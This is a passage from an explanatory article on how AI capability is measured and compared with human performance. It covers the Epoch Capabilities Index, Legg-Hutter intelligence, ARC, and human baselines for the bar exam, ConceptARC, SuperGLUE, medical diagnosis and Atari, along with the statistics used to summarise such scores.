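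Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope, a, determines how sharply the item separates test-takers just below its difficulty from those just above. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is 50%. With a slope of 1, a test-taker one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and one unit below it 27% of the time. The curve flattens towards both ends, so a rise from 98% to 99% requires as large a gain in ability as a rise from 50% to 67%.

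(A longer version adds a floor for guessing, c, so that the probability becomes c + (1 − c) times the expression above. It is the guessing correction run backwards.)

A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together come closest to reproducing the observed results. This is possible because some models have taken more than one benchmark. Suppose model X scores 50% on one benchmark and 27% on a second, and both have a slope of 1. The second benchmark must then be one unit harder. Model Y, which has taken only the first, scores 73%, so it is one unit above X. Model Z, which has taken only the second, scores 50%, so it is also one unit above X. Y and Z therefore have equal estimated abilities, even though their scores differ and they have no benchmark in common.

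This solves part of the item-mix problem, because a low score on a hard test no longer counts against a system in the same way as a low score on an easy one. However, it assumes that a more able system does better on every item. Systems A and B violate this assumption, since A is better on the easy items and B on the hard ones. If the slopes are positive, no pair of ability values can reproduce both results, so at least one of them must count as noise in the model.

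### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied the same formula to whole benchmarks instead of single items. It used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Each model gets one capability value, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope.

The formula doesn't fix the scale's zero point or unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does stretching the scale while shrinking the slopes in proportion. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an older language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a regularly updated version of the same approach, instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch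 AI's *Overview*.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks whose difficulty is the same, 145.4 points.

| Model's index value | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Because ARC-AGI is steeper, it is better at separating models close to its level, but it saturates sooner. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, November 2026) reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. With the slopes in the table, the formula predicts that a model at that level would score about 91% on WeirdML and more than 99% on ARC-AGI, where further progress would hardly show.

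The index has no maximum, so it can keep rising after individual benchmarks saturate, as long as new, harder ones are added. The least certain part is the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, which Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates, because few models have done well on them yet and most of the scores lie on the flat lower end of the curve.

Epoch AI warns that a value on its index is meaningless on its own and that only comparisons between models are informative. In theory, a gain from 100 to 110 is as large as one from 140 to 150, which would make the index an interval scale in Stevens's terms. But the equal steps come from the choice of curve, and other things people care about need not rise evenly with the index. A model's value can also change when the model hasn't, because Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 in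 *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while the November newsletter gives it 169. Between the two publications, Epoch AI also switched to a Bayesian fitting method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model. The new method gives Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

The index contains no human results, so we can't tell from it alone whether 174 is above or below a person's score. Ho and colleagues suggest two ways to make such numbers easier to interpret. The first is to use familiar models as units. On their original scale, the gap between GPT-4 and o1-mini is about half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. They point out that people's impressions of these models are vague, and that it is hard to imagine what a system two such jumps beyond the current best could do. The second, which does rely on human data, is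 to convert capability into a time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The two measures correlated strongly, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit).

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully capture a model's abilities. They used a single number for simplicity, and found that it predicted most benchmark scores fairly well. Among the exceptions, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Lee reports a similar split within the index, where Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 but trailed it on software engineering by 164 to 167. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low value even if it is very capable in its own field.

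Faults in the benchmarks also distort the index. If a developer tunes a model to do well on popular tests, the model's index value will be too high. The formula assumes that scores run from 0 to 100%, but Ho and colleagues point out that guessing gives about 25% on a four-option test and that errors in a benchmark can keep scores below 100%.

### Legg-Hutter intelligence

The Epoch index depends on which benchmarks exist and which models have taken them. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to remove both kinds of dependence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by defining a score over every task that a computer could simulate. The score of an agent π is

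Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a card game. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about one in a million.

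No procedure can calculate this score exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, including programs that are still running and might produce the right output later. In general, no method can determine whether they will.

The agent with the highest possible score, AIXI, is also incomputable. Genewein and colleagues describe it as a theoretical limit that real systems can approach only from below. Because AIXI is a learning algorithm, they say it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training method over a whole lifetime of learning, not with a finished model. A specialised algorithm may well beat AIXI on a particular benchmark. AIXI is guaranteed to overtake it only once the set of tasks is broad enough.

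The formula also depends on program length, which varies with the choice of programming language or, in the theory's terms, the reference machine that runs the program. If one language has a built-in command for mazes and another has one for card games, the same maze may take 2 bits in the first and 6 in the second. Suppose agent X earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, and agent Y does the reverse.

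| Reference machine | Weight of maze | Weight of card game | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze takes 2 bits, card game 6 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Maze takes 6 bits, card game 2 | 0.016 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

An environment's complexity differs by at most a fixed number of bits between any two universal machines, which hardly matters for environments that need very long programs. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, and environments with short programs have most of the weight.

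In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed how much a score can depend on the choice of reference machine. With the right machine, any computable way of behaving, however foolish, can score as close to the maximum as one likes. Their construction gives nearly all the weight to environments where rewards stop as soon as the agent departs from the chosen behaviour. They also proved that an AIXI agent designed around one machine can score close to the minimum on another. The choice of machine thus affects a score as the mix of easy and hard items does in an ordinary test, and the mathematics doesn't favour any particular machine. A researcher could pick one that looks natural, but would be relying on human judgement.

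### People and a simple learning program on the same test

Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried a practical test inspired by this theory in *Comparing Humans and AI Agents* (2011). Their environments were a few linked cells, in which one moving character left rewards and another left penalties. People saw the cells and characters as symbols on a screen and had to work out what to do. The program used Q-learning, a basic method that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation.

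People and the program collected similar average rewards. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues took this as raising questions about the test, including its choice of environments and its length, rather than as evidence that a simple table-updating program is about as intelligent as a person. The environments were tiny, and people couldn't use most of what they know about language, objects and other people.

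The experiment used very simple environments, so it doesn't refute the theoretical measure, but it does show one reason any such measure is hard to check. The result looked wrong because everyone already believed that people are far more intelligent than Q-learning. Without that belief, the researchers would have had less reason to suspect the test.

### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to measuring intelligence by skill at all. Developers can raise a system's skill at a fixed task by adding training data or by building the answers into the program. If two systems both won 80% of their games at a new board game, one after ten hours of practice and the other after ten thousand, a test of their play would give them the same score.

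Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Priors are what the system has before it starts to learn, and experience is what it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the final task departs from the situations it practised on. In simplified form, each task contributes

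generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the overall score is an average over the tasks, weighted by how valuable each skill is. A system gets more credit for coping with unfamiliar situations and less if it needed much help to do so. Chollet's full definition measures these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so it has the same problem of computability as the Legg-Hutter score.

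The measure still depends on people in two ways. Someone has to choose the tasks and assign their values, and Chollet recommended a range of tasks similar to the range people can do. He also argued that a fair comparison requires the person and the machine to start with similar priors. People can't remove the knowledge they are born with, so the machine's test should assume only that knowledge.

Chollet took his list of priors from developmental psychology. It covers objects that persist and affect one another by contact, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and basic arithmetic, and simple geometry such as symmetry. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), relies on these priors. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no knowledge of English or school subjects, but an intelligence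 with no concept of an object would find them far harder than people do. ARC's successors, including the interactive ARC-AGI-3, also use human performance as a reference.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, keep Chollet's emphasis on learning but reject the comparison with people. They argue that evolution made people good at what their survival required, and that people mistake this for general intelligence because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, plays badly compared with ordinary chess programs, so on this view calling him good at chess only describes his rank among people.

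Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence is a different proposed goal. A system that met it could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks beyond human ability. Its proponents prefer to measure how fast a system acquires new skills rather than use a list of tests, because the number of possible skills has no limit and nobody could test them all.

Goldfeder and colleagues also consider the Legg-Hutter score infeasible, because no system with finite resources could do well across all computable environments. They quote its creators' admission that "various practical challenges" stood in the way of a usable test. They reject Chollet's definition because it calls human-like ability general, even though Chollet himself says that it is general only in a limited sense.

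Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the human brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people always have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is a strong argument about human generality but a weaker one against human comparisons, because a reference group can be useful for measurement even if its abilities are narrow. For example, Carlsen's games still help to estimate the strength of a chess program that is weaker than he is.

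The new goal also depends on people. Its definition requires a system to exceed humans, which an evaluator can't check without knowing how well humans perform. For tasks beyond human ability, it requires the system to be useful. Goldfeder and colleagues say they haven't defined usefulness precisely, and mention economic value and agreement in society as options, both of which come from people.

Evaluators can compare how fast two systems learn one task without any human data. If one learns a game in ten hours and the other takes a hundred to reach the same standard with the same computing power, the first learns faster. Combining tasks is harder. Learning noughts and crosses in an hour is not equal to learning to predict protein structures in an hour, so an average needs weights for the tasks, and the choice of weights can change the order of the systems, just as the item mix did for A and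 B. Evaluators could use the time people need as a common unit, but the measure would then depend on human data again.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes the dependence on the choice of tasks explicit. Generality in this account is the average

G = E[Π(τ, A; B)]

where A is the system, τ is a task drawn at random from a stated distribution, B is a budget of resources such as computing power and time, and Π is a measure of performance. Without a distribution of tasks, the average has no value. System A's 82% and 43% are two values of the same expression for two distributions.

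Majumdar also argues that small changes in the task distribution can mean a system no longer qualifies as generally intelligent. How serious this is depends on what counts as small. If 1% of the tasks change, an average score between 0 and 100% can move by at most one point, which matters only if the system is close to the pass mark. If every task changes slightly, such as by rewording, the average could fall much further.

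When people choose a test's tasks, the test contains a human reference even if nobody measures a human baseline. Majumdar's argument supports this claim, but it does not justify using "human-level" as a standard. Majumdar calls the term a sociological comparison, because people differ widely and nobody has fixed which people, tasks or resources it refers to. The choice of tasks also arises with the Legg-Hutter score. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the score to tasks of current and future human interest, although a strict limit would invalidate many of the theory's guarantees.

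People can be essential to choosing a task, however, without having any part in scoring it. Biologists want to know the shapes of proteins because they matter to medicine and research, but they can judge a program such as AlphaFold by the distance between its predicted atom positions and those found in the laboratory. An average error of one ångström, a ten-billionth of a metre, has a clear meaning even if no person could make the prediction unaided. Goldfeder and colleagues have a strong case for tasks like this, where an outside measurement supplies the standard. A claim about intelligence in general has no such measurement, so its meaning depends much more on who chose the tasks. Some researchers accept this and calibrate task difficulty on people from the start.

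## Which humans is the machine compared with?

A human baseline depends on whom evaluators test, what help they allow, how many attempts they give and how they combine the results. Changing any one of these can turn a win for the machine into a loss, even though the machine's score stays the same.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-4 had scored in about the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, a qualifying exam for lawyers in many US states. The score was 298 out of 400. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, took that score as given and compared it with several groups of test-takers.

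| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | About 90th percentile | | |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test-takers who passed | 45th or 48th | 69th | 15th |

The exam's organisers don't publish percentiles, so unofficial estimates usually rely on charts that Illinois released for a similar exam. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score lower than the July candidates. GPT-4 scored about 34 points above the February median of about 264 and 16 points above the July median of about 282.

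The figures for first-time candidates are less direct, because Martínez estimated them by assuming that scores are normally distributed. For those who passed, the paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile and its main text gives the 45th. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who made the original calculation reject Martínez's conclusion.

The right group depends on the purpose of the comparison. Judging whether GPT-4 would pass the bar exam requires only the pass mark, not a percentile. A comparison with lawyers should use candidates who passed, since the others can't practise. Compared with that group, GPT-4 was close to the middle overall but near the bottom on the essays. Martínez also found problems in how the essays had been graded.

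Martínez adds that people take the exam closed-book, while GPT-4 could draw on the huge amount of text in its training data, as if it had the books open. The argument is only partly convincing, because candidates also rely on what they have memorised, but it is a good reason not to treat equal exam scores as equal skill in legal work.

### One attempt or three

ConceptARC is a set of 480 puzzles in the same format as Chollet's ARC, designed to be easy for people. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) gave them to 415 people online, who had to draw the correct output grid, in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports an overall human accuracy of 91%. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports a human score of 73%, using data from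 the same experiment.

The 91% and 73% figures appear to differ because of the number of attempts counted. People had three tries at each puzzle. The 91% includes puzzles solved on any try, while the 73% includes only those solved on the first.

OpenAI's o3 model solved 77.1% of the puzzles in a single attempt. That is above the human score of 73% and below the 91%, but only the first comparison gives the model and the humans the same number of attempts. Beger and colleagues also ran o3 three times on a subset of 48 puzzles, which allows an estimate of its score with three attempts. It gave 107 correct answers out of 144, and on 39 puzzles it was either right all three times or wrong all three times. It was right once or twice on each of the other nine, so it solved between 30 and 32 puzzles every time and between 39 and 41 at least once.

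With three attempts each, o3 scores 81% to 85% and people score 91%, so people seem to be ahead. With one attempt each, o3 is ahead by four points. The subset is too small to settle which is better, and o3's three runs were independent, so it could not learn from a failed attempt.

The form of the puzzle matters much more. People saw coloured grids, while o3 received rows of numbers standing for the colours. When o3 had to work from images, its accuracy fell to 5.6%, or 29.2% if it could write and run Python code. Nobody has tested people on the rows of numbers, which they might well find harder than the grids.

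The human score also depends on whose answers the researchers keep. Moskvichev and colleagues excluded 67 of their 482 participants, 55 for empty or nonsensical explanations and 12 for failing at least two of the simplest puzzles. Participants could finish sooner by pretending to fail than by trying, so a score that included everyone would have reflected motivation as well as ability. But excluding people for poor results also removes some who tried and failed.

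### Typical people, the best person and pooled answers

Researchers can combine the same human answers in several ways. Suppose a system scores 7 on a ten-question test, and five people score 5, 6, 6, 7 and 9. Eight of the questions have correct answers from most of the group, and every question has a correct answer from at least one person.

| Human statistic | Human score | System's result |
|---|---|---|
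| Median person | 6 | Ahead |
| Mean | 6.6 | Ahead |
| Majority vote | 8 | Behind |
| Best person | 9 | Behind |
| At least one person right | 10 | Behind |

A majority vote can be much more accurate than the individual voters. If five people each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. But if each person is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the questions are misleading, voting lowers accuracy to 32%.

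The best human score on a test tends to rise with the number of people who take it, because a larger group is more likely to include someone very able or someone who was lucky that day. Ten-person panels, such as those for ARC-AGI-3, would usually have a higher best score than five-person panels.

The most generous statistic counts a question as solved if anyone in the group solved it. Beger and colleagues found that at least one person had described the intended rule for 476 of the 480 ConceptARC puzzles, with about eight or more people attempting each. This shows that nearly all the puzzles are within human reach, but it would overstate what a group could achieve together, because a real team also has to recognise which member is right. Pooling also raises models' scores. The model o3 found the intended rule for 412 puzzles in at least one of its text-based runs, and o3, Claude Sonnet 4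 and Gemini 2.5 Pro together found it for 454.

### "Superhuman" scores on language tests

Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined benchmarks on which language systems had passed the human baseline. Such results led to claims of "superhuman" ability, which here means only better than the baseline, not better than every human. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten tests of English understanding, the best systems of the time beat the baseline on six. The human scores came from very different procedures.

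| Test | Source of the human score | People | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | Majority of five, 100 questions | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | Majority of five, 500 of 3,000 questions | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| MultiRC (reading several sentences) | Majority of four, all 166 items | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| WiC (meanings of words in context) | Average of individuals, 300 of 1,400 questions | 80.0 | 77.7 |

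On most of the tests, people answered a small sample of the questions while the systems answered all of them. For BoolQ, the sample was 100 questions, or 3% of the test. People scored 89% on it, with a margin of error of about six points either way, so the system's lead of 3.4 points could be due to the choice of questions.

WiC is the only test in the table on which people outscored the machine, even though its human baseline averages individual scores instead of taking a majority vote. If five people who each scored the average of 80% had voted, and their errors were independent, the baseline would have been about 94%.

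Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD, another reading test, to $23.75 on six of the ten tests. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay contributed to the gap between people and systems on ReCoRD. That is plausible, but low pay can't fully explain the systems' success, because they also beat people on BoolQ, one of the six tests with the highest pay.

On the six better-paid tests, workers could take part only if they scored at or above the median in a training round. This flaw probably raised the human baseline, because it removed roughly the weaker half of the workers.

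The answer keys also had errors. According to one BoolQ passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the key marks "true" for the question of whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. A careful reader loses a point here, while a system can sometimes gain one by learning patterns that the training and test questions share. These problems make the systems' victories unreliable, but they don't show that people would have won a fair contest.

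Some questions may have no single right answer. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and social situations. Their 117 participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether statements are supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The official label for "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was unsupportive, but participants rated the statement's supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average.

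A system that reproduced every official answer would beat these people by 30 points, but this would mainly show that it agreed with whoever wrote the key. The participants used sliders instead of choosing an option, which may account for some of the disagreement. For subjective questions, Ying and colleagues recommend checking whether a system's answers vary in the same way as people's do. They call this human-like performance, as opposed to human-level performance, which means matching or exceeding people's accuracy.

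### Physicians without reference materials

A larger gap appears in a medical study from Microsoft, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025). The study turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive exercises. A physician or AI system starts with a short summary of the patient, asks questions and orders tests, then commits to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file supplies the findings.

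The human baseline came from 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. They worked on the 56 most recent cases and were right 19.9% of the time on average. The best physician reached 41%. On all 304 cases, Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, reached about 80% at a lower average cost for tests than the physicians, and 85.5% in its most accurate version. It did about as well on the 56 cases that the physicians saw.

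Nori and colleagues barred the physicians from using search engines, language models or other online medical sources, because the cases are online and a search might have turned up the published answer. The researchers acknowledge that physicians normally consult guidelines, textbooks and colleagues. The physicians had no time limit but were told to complete as many cases as possible, and they averaged 11.8 minutes per case.

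All 21 physicians were generalists, 17 of them in primary care. A generalist who suspected a rare cancer would usually refer the patient to a specialist, who would arrange the decisive tests. MAI-DxO has a language model play five roles, including one that challenges the leading diagnosis and one that watches costs. Its most accurate version runs several of these panels and combines their conclusions. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or with a hospital team.

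The study doesn't show how a team would have done, but a rough calculation shows how much the choice between an individual and a team might matter. The physicians gave 764 diagnoses, nearly 14 per case. If each had an independent 19.9% chance of being right, at least one would be right in about 95% of cases. The real figure is probably much lower because physicians tend to find the same cases hard. A team would also have to pick out the right diagnosis.

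The 60-point gap is too large to attribute to chance, and even the best physician scored far below MAI-DxO. The study is therefore good evidence that MAI-DxO outperforms generalists who work alone without reference materials. It is weaker evidence about hospital care, where physicians have colleagues and reference materials. It also provides little evidence about everyday patients, because the journal chooses cases for their difficulty and none of the patients was healthy. Nori and colleagues therefore couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a healthy person with an illness.

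Some comparisons use specialists as the baseline. Romero and colleagues report that experts average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, while leading models score 85% to 88%. The 70% comes from experts answering questions in their own subjects, and a single physicist who took the whole test would probably score lower. The models' lead is therefore more impressive than a lead over individual scientists would be, but it doesn't show that they outperform the best specialists on exam questions or average specialists in research.

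### A representative sample of educated adults

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, compares machines with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, rather than with experts or whoever was available. The sample is broad in order to show the full range of human ability, but it is limited to adults with this level of education on the grounds that real-world work depends on knowledge and skills that people usually develop as adults and through formal education.

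The education requirement makes the standard harder to meet. Suppose 80% of adults have finished upper secondary school, and a system outperforms half of them and 90% of the other adults. The system is at the 50th percentile of the proposed sample but at the 58th percentile of all adults.

The framework's rule that people get the same tools as the system could change a result completely. In the invented example, the median person scored 60% on long multiplication and the system scored 99%. With a calculator, almost everyone would get nearly everything right, so the system's score would no longer stand out.

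A representative sample of adults contains few experts in any one field. If one adult in 500 is a practising lawyer, a sample of 1,000 will contain about two. A system at the 99th percentile for legal reasoning could score below both lawyers, because ten people in the sample could score higher than it.

The framework partly addresses this problem by calling for further scrutiny even of a system at the 99th percentile in every area, because no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability. A stronger test would require the system to match the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. The framework also rates systems on ten broad mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning, instead of occupations, and requires separate tests of any system on the work it will do.

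A broad sample of people is a sensible choice for judging progress towards general human ability, but it does not support claims that a system can do expert work. Readers could easily confuse its percentiles with those in the earlier Levels of AGI, which refer only to skilled adults and are often much stricter.

Most researchers use much narrower samples than either scheme requires. Romero and colleagues say that AI researchers often test whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. They propose adjusting such results to estimate how the world's population would do.

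### How often papers report a baseline

Many benchmark papers report no human results. *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 papers on language-model benchmarks, recorded a human baseline for 146 papers and none for 305. These counts add up to 451 rather than 445, but the share with a baseline is about a third whichever total is used.

Papers that give a human score often leave out how the researchers obtained it. Kang and colleagues audited 101 image-question benchmarks and found that about 28% of the reports gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. The studies may have been careful, but readers can't check that without these details.

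Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in *Model evaluations need rigorous and transparent human baselines* (2025). According to Romero and colleagues' summary, the review found small or convenience samples, different test questions for people and models, and no estimates of uncertainty.

Reporting standards could fix some of this. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, developers state how many people took the human test, how they were recruited, and how the test differed from the one given to the AI. Developers with no human baseline have to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement.

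### When a weak baseline is better than none

Good baselines are expensive, but readers may still learn more from a rough one than from an accuracy score alone. A reader couldn't tell from o3's 29.2% on the ConceptARC images whether the model was poor or the puzzles were extremely hard. The human score of 73% shows that ordinary people can do most of them. A different sample of people might have scored 65% or 80%, but is very unlikely to have scored as low as o3.

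The same baseline is much less useful for o3's text score, which is only four points above it. A gap that small could disappear with slightly more motivated participants or a second attempt. A baseline therefore has to be better when the scores being compared are close.

The direction of the bias also matters. If people win under conditions that held them back, readers can safely conclude that the machine is worse. On WiC, for example, people won although their baseline used individual scores and not a vote. If people lose under such conditions, as the physicians did without their reference materials, readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from the conditions. The reverse holds when the baseline favours people. A system that beat well-paid specialists with plenty of time and several attempts would very probably beat them in ordinary conditions too.

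To use a weak baseline in this way, readers need to know how the researchers obtained it. The published human score on V\*, a test of finding small details in large images, was about 99%, but Kang and colleagues' participants reached only 60.6%, even with unlimited time and the question in advance. A model scoring 80% would therefore be well below one human baseline and well above the other. One likely reason for the lower human score is that the details were too small to make out on a screen of fixed size. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different sets of questions and answer formats.

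Kang and colleagues point out that the published scores were meant only to show that people could do the tasks. A handful of participants is enough for that. The scores become misleading when others treat them as the level of human ability. On the leaderboard for SQuAD2.0, a reading test, the human baseline had fallen to 30th place by 2023, so readers could conclude that 29 systems read better than people. But the human score came from workers who were paid $10.50 an hour and told to spend one minute on each question. Without a baseline, readers might have remained unsure how the systems compared with people, which would have been better than drawing the wrong conclusion.

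Even a good human baseline applies only to the questions that people answered. Romero and colleagues note that it loses much of its value when a harder test replaces a saturated one. Researchers then have to recruit people again or find a way to estimate human scores from the difficulty of the new questions.

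## How is a raw score converted into a percentage of human performance?

Once researchers have a human baseline, they can report a system's score as a percentage of it. The best-known conversion comes from research on Atari video games, whose points mean different things in each game. A good score is about 20 in Pong and tens of thousands in Video Pinball. The conversion puts all the games on one scale by setting random play to 0 and the human baseline to 1, or 100%:

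human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

### Atari from DQN to Agent57

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) used this formula in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. Their program, DQN, learned 49 Atari games by trial and error from the screen image and the score. The human baseline came from one professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played about 20 rounds of up to five minutes each.

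| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.7 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 132% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

Pong shows why the formula subtracts the random score. A random player loses by about 20 points, so even a draw takes some skill. Without the subtraction, DQN would score 203% and random play −223%.

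The subtraction can also inflate a result. In Video Pinball, DQN scored about two and a half times as many points as the tester, but its normalised score is 25 times the tester's. The tester scored only 1,041 points more than random play, and the formula divides by that margin, so a slightly higher or lower score for the tester would have changed DQN's percentage a lot.

DQN exceeded 75% of the tester's score on 29 of the 49 games. Mnih and colleagues described this result as comparable to human play. In *Agent57* (2020), Badia, Piot and colleagues at DeepMind presented the first program to beat the human baseline on every game in an extended set of 57. Another DeepMind program, MuZero, had a higher mean and median across the same games but fell short of the human score on six.

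None of these programs had to beat a strong player. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) made this criticism in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* and proposed human world records as the baseline. The Breakout record is 864 points, compared with the tester's 31.8. Using the record in the formula lowers DQN's result from 1,327% to 46%. In Video Pinball, where the record is over 89 million, DQN's result falls from 2,539% to 0.03%.

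The records are also a flawed baseline, because they come from games of unlimited length. A Video Pinball player who rarely loses a ball can keep scoring for hours, while DQN and the tester had five minutes, so the 0.03% reflects playing time as well as skill. But the criticism of the word "superhuman" holds, because beating a tester with two hours' practice doesn't show that a program plays better than every human, and in Breakout DQN clearly didn't.

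### Mean, median and capped mean

Researchers usually combine the percentages for many games into one figure. Suppose a system gets human-normalised scores of 1,000%, 50%, 50% and 20% on four games.

| Summary | Result | Another set of scores with the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 280% | 280%, 280%, 280%, 280% |
| Median | 50% | 60%, 50%, 50%, 0% |
| Mean after capping each score at 100% | 55% | 55%, 55%, 55%, 55% |

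The mean makes the system look almost three times as good as people, although the system reaches the human baseline on only one of the four tasks. The median is closer to the typical result but wouldn't change if the best score rose to 5,000% or the worst fell to zero. The capped mean stops a huge lead on one task from making up for failures elsewhere, but it counts 1,000% the same as 100%, and a system that is mediocre at everything could have the same capped mean as this one.

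The choice of summary statistic changes which Atari program ranks higher. MuZero had a higher mean and median than Agent57, but its capped mean was about 90%, compared with 100% for Agent57. Badia and colleagues wanted a program that was competent at every game, and the capped mean rewards that. The uncapped scores would be more useful to a researcher who wanted to know how far a method could go on suitable games.

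In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues objected that a few outlying games can dominate the mean score, and that a program could score zero on nearly half the games without affecting the median. They also found that researchers often trained each program only a few times, so luck could explain many reported improvements.

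They recommended the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all runs and games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With one run per task, our system's interquartile mean is 50%. This statistic is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and uses more of the data than the median. But it discards the 20% score along with the 1,000% score, so it is a poor guide to a system's weakest tasks.

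Agarwal and colleagues therefore didn't rely on it alone. They asked researchers to report an uncertainty range for every summary and to plot the share of runs that reach each score. For our system, the plot would show all four tasks at 20% or above, three at 50% or above, and one at 100% or above. They also suggested the optimality gap, the average shortfall below a target. With human performance as the target, the gap is 45%, which is 100% minus the capped mean.

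### How the human panel can reverse a ranking

Even with a fixed summary statistic, the choice of human baseline can determine which system ranks first. Suppose system X scores 20 and 5 on two tasks, system Y scores 10 on both, and random play scores 0.

| Human scores | X as a share of human | Y as a share of human | Mean for X | Mean for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 200% and 50% | 100% and 100% | 125% | 100% |
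| 20 and 5 | 100% and 100% | 50% and 200% | 100% | 125% |

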